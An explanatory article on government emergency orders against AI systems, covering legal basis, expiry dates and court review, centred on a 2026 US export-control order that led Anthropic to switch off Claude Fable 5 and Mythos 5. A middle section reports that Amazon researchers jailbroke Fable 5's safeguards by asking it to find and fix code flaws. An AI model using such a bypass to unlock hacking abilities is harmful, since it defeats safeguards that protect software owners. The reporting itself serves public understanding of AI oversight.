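# Published reasons, expiry dates and court review for government emergency orders against AI systems

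## What an emergency order against an AI system is

An emergency order against an AI system is a binding government instruction to suspend, modify or restrict the system at once, before any ordinary hearing or rulemaking. Rulemaking is slower because an agency publishes a draft rule and collects comments before issuing a final version that applies to everyone. Authorities in Italy, Indonesia, Brazil and the United States took roughly this kind of action between January 2025 and June 2026. In the best-known case, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

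An emergency order can stop a real danger quickly. It can also rest on a mistake, exceed the law, or be used to punish a company that the government dislikes, and the company has little time to object. This is why people disagree about whether governments should have to publish the legal basis for these orders, set an expiry date and allow a challenge in court.

### Suspending, modifying and restricting

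Suspension takes the system away from its users. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced an urgent order requiring the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately (Garante privacy, 2025, *Intelligenza artificiale*). A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect suspended DeepSeek in Italy. The authority had asked the companies for information two days earlier and given them 20 days to reply, according to D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU data protection law did not bind them, and the authority issued the order the same day. Indonesia acted more directly in January 2026, when it became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network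 X, as Citizen Digital reported in *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*.

A modification order leaves the system running but makes the developer change it, for example by disabling a capability. On 11 February 2026, two Brazilian agencies ordered X to stop Grok at once from generating sexualised content of minors, or of identifiable adults who had not consented, and to document within five business days that the fix worked (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*). Compliance with a modification order is harder to check than compliance with a shutdown order, because a regulator has to test the model to learn whether it has stopped doing something. In the Brazilian authorities' preliminary tests, Grok apparently kept producing the images after X had reported its corrections.

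A restriction leaves the system unchanged but limits who may use it. The June order limited use by nationality. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department used a list instead. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that made Mythos 5 available without a licence to entities named in an annex.

The effect of an emergency order depends at least as much on what the developer can technically do as on the order's wording. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so a restriction on foreigners became in practice a suspension for everyone, including Americans. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to build controls in advance that can stop a model's inference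 (the computation that produces its answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the homeland security secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on the model to an earlier version.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much an order can achieve depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or to a cloud company. A user's question travels over the internet to those computers, where the model produces an answer, and only the answer is sent back. The user never receives the weights, the billions of numbers that make the model work. Every use passes through machines that the company controls, so the company can end all use by refusing requests. Anthropic reports in *Statement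 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the June letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It did not need its customers' cooperation to comply.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and run if they have enough computing power. The developer can't reach the copies, which are on machines around the world. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, states that nobody can recall such a model after release. Users can also get round its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. A modification order is therefore no more effective than a suspension, since the developer can publish a corrected version but nobody has to install it.

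A government can still order the developer to stop distributing the weights, download sites to remove the files, and companies that sell hosted access to the same model to stop selling it. These orders will deter casual users but do little to stop a determined user who already has a copy or knows someone who does.

DeepSeek falls on both sides of this line because it offered a hosted chatbot and also released its model openly. The Italian order applied to the chatbot, so someone in Milan who had downloaded the weights could keep running them at home. That hardly mattered for the Italian authority's purpose, because it was worried about personal data flowing to China, and a model on a home computer need not send any. If the authority had instead been worried about something the model could do, such as finding flaws in other people's software, the same order would have missed most of the problem,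 because anyone with the weights could still use that capability.

Legislators seem to have had hosted models in mind. The Kill Switch Act would cover companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A developer that only posts weights for download probably would not be covered, although the homeland security secretary could revise the definitions each year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available.

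The useful time for an order also differs, and for an open-weight model it is before release. Officials can act against a hosted model at any time, and they can also undo a mistake, since the developer can restore the service about as fast as it removed it. Customers will still have lost access in the meantime, and some will have moved to a competitor.

### The three requirements

A *published legal basis* is a public statement of the law on which an order rests. A *statement of reasons* also gives the facts and the reasoning. A government can cite the law without giving its reasons. In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A fuller statement can be short. Before the Grok order,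 the Brazilian government bodies involved issued a recommendation to X, in which they stated that anyone on X could see the deepfakes, whatever their age, and that the complaints they had received largely matched press reports.

Publication is meant to prevent orders that exceed their legal authority or hide their real motive. It also lets other developers learn what would bring the same treatment on them. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the US government had not published the June order, its reasons or its legal basis. Outside lawyers could check whether the order fit the law only after Bloomberg published the letter, four days after Anthropic received it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that the department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries but had restricted the nationals of every foreign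 country.

An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, is a date on which an order ends unless the government renews it. It is meant to stop a crisis measure from staying in force because nobody gets round to removing it. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Under wording like that, officials can keep an order in force by doing nothing, and the company has to persuade them to lift it. If the order has an expiry date, officials must decide whether to renew it and argue that the danger persists, though they can still renew it out of habit.

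*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether the law allowed an order and whether officials followed the procedure the law requires. The court does not judge whether the order was wise. Without review, the officials who issue an order also make the final decision on whether they had the power to issue it. Checks inside the government may be limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

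An order can meet one of these requirements and fail the other two. If the homeland security secretary shut down a model under the Kill Switch Act as drafted, the developer could challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no end date and doesn't require a public statement of the law or the facts behind an order. Congress would get a report, and users would get a notice that the order existed and might affect them. In Italy's case against DeepSeek, the authority published the full text of its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, and named the article of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation it relied on, but it described the limit as "definitiva" and gave no end date. On D'Ottavio's reading, the limit lasts until the companies have cleared up and fixed the problems, so its end depends on what they do rather than on a date.

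### Courts, hearings and secret evidence

Emergency orders normally come from the *executive*, the branch of government that carries out the law. It consists of presidents, ministers and the agencies under them. A *court* is separate from the executive and can strike an order down, but only after somebody brings a case.

A *hearing* is the affected party's chance to answer the government's claims before someone with the power to decide. It ordinarily comes before the government acts, but in an emergency it may come afterwards. For example, a food inspector may close a kitchen today and hear the owner next week. The Kill Switch Act would also put the hearing after the order. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal.

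Lawsuits take months or years, so a company that sues over a shutdown usually also asks for *interim relief*, a court's temporary suspension of the order while the case goes on. This can matter more to the company than the final judgment, because its product would otherwise stay off until the case ends. In the United States, interim relief is generally a preliminary injunction or a stay. Judges consider, among other things, whether the challenger is likely to win and whether it would meanwhile suffer harm that a later victory could not repair.

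A case becomes *moot* when the disputed act has ended and the court has nothing left to decide. One company sued over the June order on 23 June, and the Commerce Department later withdrew the controls, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Such a withdrawal lets the government argue that the case is moot, although US courts make exceptions, for instance where officials could easily do the same thing again. An order that expires after ten days does less damage than an open-ended one, but it may end before any judge has ruled on it, so requiring an expiry date can make court review harder to obtain.

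*Classified evidence* is information that the government restricts to people with a security clearance. In some cases a judge may read it privately while the company's lawyers see only a summary, or nothing. The judge can then check the government's claims against the evidence, but the company's lawyers are not there to point out what is wrong with it.

### The laws governments reach for

Officials have mostly acted against AI systems with powers that legislators wrote for other purposes, though the European Union's AI Act is a partial exception. *Export control* law lets a government require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad or to a foreign person, and the US Commerce Department can impose that requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. *Emergency economic powers*, in the US chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA),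 let a president block transactions and property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, but Harvard Law Review notes that the statute protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. *Procurement exclusion* means a government stops buying from a company, as when the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026. *Data protection* law lets a regulator forbid the processing of personal data, as Italy did to stop DeepSeek. *Product safety* law lets regulators recall dangerous goods or ban their sale, though lawyers can dispute whether a hosted model is a product. *Telecom suspension* means ordering network operators to cut a connection or block a service, which works even against a foreign developer that ignores the government.

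### Three positions

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that governments should have some such power. Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides disagree about how much has to happen before an order takes effect and how much has to happen soon afterwards.

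Supporters of fast executive orders hold that officials must be able to stop a dangerous system immediately and with few conditions. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors and the advocacy groups quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) lean towards this view. Others would let officials act first if, within days, they publish the legal basis, accept an expiry date and defend the order in court. A third group thinks the government should have to convince a court of the danger before it switches anything off.

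## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. At launch Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. That claim mattered because the company also says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

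### From release to withdrawal

By 12 June, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was a *jailbreak*, which means wording a request so that the model does something its developer meant to block. Five other companies testing the release also found it, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

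The two sides give different accounts of what came next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the administration then imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort (Rozenshtein describes both this version and the company's). Anthropic's public statements of 12 and 30 June mention neither a request nor a refusal. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted it on Friday 12 June, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a few hours to fix the problem, which it fixed later that month. The same person said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved its deployment, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military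 intelligence* (2026).

The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. A US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while it was testing the models.

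On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department for talks, which continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, though only for users the government had approved.

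Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. Fable 5 was back the next day. Bove (2026) called its return the start of "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business describes it as unlocking the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If the administration's account is right, the danger was serious, because any Fable 5 customer in any country could have had a tool that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release.

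Anthropic's statement of 12 June described a much smaller problem. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. By the end of the month, Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and run its own comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write that code too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

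This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A bypass demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Testing this would mean trying it on hard flaws and comparing the results with what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has summarised it fairly.

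The government has published even less. In July, a congresswoman asked Kessler, the Commerce Department's export control chief, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. Kessler attributed such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. But according to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

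It is also unclear which danger the government had in mind. Sacks cited the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter, on Reuters' reading, was about military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries obtaining the models. Semafor reports a further worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. These dangers call for different remedies. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a better *classifier*, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Improving the classifier on Fable 5 would not address the risk from an unsuitable partner who already had Mythos 5.

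The bypass looks minor on the public evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but even a short statement of reasons would have given people something to test the suspicion against.

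### The legal theory

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Normally anyone can check those rules to see which goods need a licence for which destinations. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement without first publishing it in the rules, and it takes effect at once.

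The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop semiconductors and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters named specific counterparties, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national worldwide, a breadth Just Security called unprecedented.

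Lutnick cited two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the regulations, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under the section's narrow definitions, the user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, and the use must involve developing, producing, running or maintaining listed military items.

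A dentist in Lyon who uses Fable 5 to write letters is far from military-intelligence use. The government could answer that the rule depends on the risk of diversion, not on the first recipient's address. A GRU officer can also open an account from Lyon, and an online service may not notice. On that view, only a worldwide requirement removes the risk. But this argument depends on how well Anthropic screens its users and what an officer could do with the model, and Lutnick's letter apparently contained no facts about either. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

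Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA and requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", including by informing a person that a licence is needed. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The provision suits a worldwide order better than section 744.22 because it is not tied to a list of countries. However, it applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section (reproduced in full by FindLaw). The president leads that process with several departments, and they must consider how far the technology already exists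 abroad and how controls would affect its development in the United States. There must also be a period for public comment. Nothing public suggests that the government had put Fable 5, Mythos 5 or similar models through this process.

The order needed to be both immediate and broad, and neither section allowed both. Lutnick could act overnight under section 744.22, but only against a particular military risk. The much wider control that section 4817 could support required a slow procedure first. The department might reply that ECRA separately requires the secretary to set up ways of informing individual companies that they need a licence, and that it includes a catch-all power to take other necessary action.

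Another, less discussed limit in section 4817 bars the secretary from using the section to control anything protected by IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. That includes "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit on IEEPA that export control law lacks. That seems wrong for controls under section 4817, which borrows IEEPA's list. No court has decided whether a model's answers are informational materials. If they are, the limit would count directly against the June order.

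### Whether using a model is exporting it

Both provisions cover only exports, reexports and transfers. The order therefore depends on whether Anthropic exports something when it lets a person use a model that stays on computers in the United States.

For foreigners inside the country, the department relied on the concept of a *deemed export*. The law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This makes sense for a visiting engineer who studies jet engine blueprints in Ohio and flies home knowing how to build one. Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights are in roughly that position, but ordinary users are not, because they never receive the weights or the code.

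BIS's past statements mostly favour the view that use does not count as release. In 2016 it explained that seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to technology, does not necessarily amount to a release. The deemed export rule also excludes *object code*, the machine-readable form in which people run programs, although a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. In opinions from 2009 and 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud company is not the exporter of technology that its customers create on its machines and download, according to Latham & Watkins's summary in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The cloud analogy is imperfect because a cloud customer brings its own program and data, whereas Anthropic's model produces the answer itself.

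In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a critic of the order, takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, and judges give such evidence little weight. In a 2022 case about a different part of ECRA, a textile company argued that a pending bill would be pointless if the department already had the power in question. The court replied that an unenacted bill can't create a clear legal command.

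The government has two counterarguments. The first is *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it can hardly say that use never transfers the underlying technology. But distillation requires systematic querying on a large scale, so it is hard to see how it would make a tourist's ten questions an export. The second argument, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are controlled "technology" because they contain information that someone needs to build a cyberattack tool. That would cover only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, so the dispute would again be about the jailbreak.

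According to the passage that News Times reprinted, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic publicly described this as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. If using a model does not count as exporting it, the company could arguably have complied with a much smaller shutdown, keeping foreign staff away from the weights while continuing to serve its customers.

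Few lawyers would have recommended this. Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and the courts have let the department impose civil penalties on companies that help someone else break export rules, even without proof that the companies knew. FedEx lost a case on this point in 2022. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sold access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, would have had the same worry. When the penalties are this severe, companies will tend to follow the broadest reading of an unclear order.

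### Publication, expiry and court

The June order did badly on all three requirements. The press, not the Commerce Department, published the wording of the order and of the 26 June letter. Bloomberg found no reasons in the order, while Reuters wrote that Lutnick named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both can be right, because that risk is more or less the test in section 744.22. Lutnick seems to have repeated the legal standard without saying why the models met it.

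The order had no expiry date, and Lutnick could reimpose its controls with another letter even after withdrawing them. When he restored some institutions' access to Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", Axios reported. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that when he withdrew the controls on 30 June, he reserved the right to bring them back if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

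Court review is the most complicated of the three, because Congress deliberately restricted it. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes them consult the public before issuing rules and lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside, for example because the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts what the department does under ECRA from nearly all of this. Those functions "shall not be subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706", which are the Act's parts on rulemaking, hearings and court review. A judge therefore can't ask the ordinary question of whether Lutnick had good enough evidence.

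One of the two exceptions covers civil penalties, so a company that the department wants to fine is entitled to a hearing. Anthropic could have got a hearing by ignoring the letter and waiting to be prosecuted, but that is not a practical way to get to court. The list also omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request documents, although ECRA keeps much licensing information confidential.

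A challenger could still claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Judges developed this kind of claim long before the Administrative Procedure Act, and they reserve it for extreme cases. FedEx used it to challenge the department's penalty rules in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. Judge Millett (2022) explained there that the challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress, and that ordinary mistakes of law or fact are not enough. She repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

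Eleven days later the same court decided the textile case, in which Changji Esquel, a spinning company in Xinjiang, challenged a ban on receiving American exports. The department had accused it of using forced labour. Changji Esquel argued that the provision on the export blacklist covered weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) held that ECRA's catch-all power supported the listing, and added that courts owe the government extra deference on national security and foreign affairs. He also doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim when an agency breaches its own regulations rather than a statute.

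These two decisions would make a challenge to the June order difficult but perhaps not hopeless. The complaint that Lutnick applied section 744.22 to the whole world instead of a few countries looks weak, since that section is only a regulation. The complaint about section 4817 is stronger, because the statute itself requires a prior process with public comment. Changji Esquel lost partly because nothing in ECRA clearly forbade what the department had done. Lawyers for an AI company could argue that ECRA does clearly forbid what it did here, though the government would no doubt invoke the catch-all power again. On whether use is export, the challenger would have to persuade a judge that the department's reading was plainly wrong, not just a considerable stretch.

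Constitutional claims are a separate matter. FedEx also argued that the penalty rules violated due process, and the trial judge considered and rejected that argument. A developer or user might also argue that the order restricted speech, but no American court has settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model's output.

### Congress asks, and a customer sues

The first formal questions came from four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, who sent Lutnick twelve on 18 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted to know every law the department relied on, the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models still on sale had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and how long it had been given.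 Several questions concerned what would have to happen for the controls to end and who would decide. Together, the questions come close to outlining a statement of reasons. The members set a deadline of 26 June and offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

In July, Kessler defended the lack of interagency review by saying that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. This appears to be correct for a letter under section 744.22. But it does not address section 4817, which requires other departments to help identify the technology before the commerce secretary controls it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be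 scrutinising the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), and that model outputs are protected informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't make up weeks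 lost in such a fast-moving market.

Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic was negotiating every day with the officials it would have had to sue, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The party with the most at stake and the most knowledge of the facts therefore had strong reasons to stay out of court.

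Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the controls were gone a week after Legion sued, and that Legion dropped the case. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the legal theory behind the order is as uncertain as it was on 12 June, and the department is free to use it again.

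### Pressure without an order

Anthropic got its models back partly by making promises. According to Baran's account of the withdrawal letter, it agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. Anthropic's own list includes early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and a significant allocation of computing power for government research. The company had already been doing some of this voluntarily for nearly two years, and it says it wants such rules in law for the whole industry. But no statute required these commitments, and a company whose main product is switched off would find it hard to refuse them.

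OpenAI seems to have been under government pressure too, without receiving a letter. On 26 June, the day of Mythos 5's partial release, it offered its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Neither Semafor nor Axios mentions an order requiring this. OpenAI complained that the government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable.

An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework that would let developers show the government their models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that path, apparently referring to Anthropic's loss of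 its two best models for over two weeks.

The White House says that it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it has described the contents only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that it has not named the participating companies or stated a legal basis. Allen's organisation, the advocacy group Protect Democracy, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for them and asked for a preliminary injunction. Allen argues that the framework has no legal authority. Officials need no special statute to invite a company to a meeting, so that matters much less if the scheme is truly voluntary than if companies take part because they fear a letter. The lawsuit can at most produce documents, which might show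 why companies take part, but it can't reverse a decision about who gets a model.

This bears on a common objection to strict rules for emergency orders. An official who must publish reasons, accept an expiry date and answer to a judge may phone the company instead of issuing an order. If the company complies, the public learns even less than it would have from a secret letter. This incentive is real, and formal rules are unlikely to remove it.

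The events of summer 2026 don't fit very well with the objection that stricter rules would increase informal pressure. Formal orders under ECRA were about as easy to issue as they could be, with no publication, no end date and hardly any review, yet officials still used informal pressure. By Sacks's account, they asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 before they ordered anything, and the order then made later requests to other companies more persuasive. An official's request carries weight when the official can easily carry out the threat behind it. Stricter rules would make requests more attractive to officials but weaken that threat. It is hard to tell from one summer which effect is larger, so stricter rules might not increase informal pressure.

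American courts can also examine whether a government request is in effect an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent its lists to the police, and an officer would visit to ask what a distributor had done. One distributor stopped filling orders and returned the unsold copies. The Court held that the scheme was in effect censorship, and that it was unconstitutional partly because it gave publishers no hearing and no prompt decision by a judge.

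The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce one private party into punishing another's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider factors such as the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, and whether the listener reasonably heard a threat. Kessler's remark about tools would be useful evidence on all of these.

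Neither case applies easily to AI models. Both protect speech against officials who dislike its content, while a request to hold back a model because it can break into computers looks more like a safety measure, at least on its face. Anthropic could argue that officials were punishing it for its public stand on military uses of AI, but it would need to prove that motive. OpenAI would have a weaker basis for such an argument. Even a company that won on the principle might get little relief. An appeals court later dismissed the NRA's damages claim against Vullo because it found that the law had not been clear enough at the time to make the regulator personally liable.

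In both cases, the party that sued was not the one officials had pressured. The publishers sued after the distributor gave in, and the NRA sued after the insurers settled. Legion's suit over Fable 5 follows this pattern, but a customer of an AI company is in a weaker position than a publisher whose own books have disappeared from the shops. A few weeks after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of posts, because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the harm. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not on the list would likewise have to prove that the government kept it off, and the documents that might prove this are the kind that Protect Democracy is suing to see.

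## The case for fast executive orders with few conditions

Officials defended the June order mainly by citing danger and said little about procedure. David Sacks gave the fullest defence in a post on X the day after the letter. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that the company had turned down a "reasonable safety request", according to ANI's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026). He responded to Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor by writing, "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG believe." This implies that when a developer and the government disagree about a danger, the government's view should prevail until somebody fixes the problem.

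Sacks also had a partial answer to the demand for an expiry date. The administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". An order that ends when the danger does arguably makes more sense than one that ends on a date guessed in advance, but the officials who issued the order also decide when the danger is over. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was blunter about priorities, saying, "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation."

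Campaigners and legislators want a clear shutdown power for the future. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, says officials need a power to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu published Leahy's statement in support of the Kill Switch Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). A day later, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs'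 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

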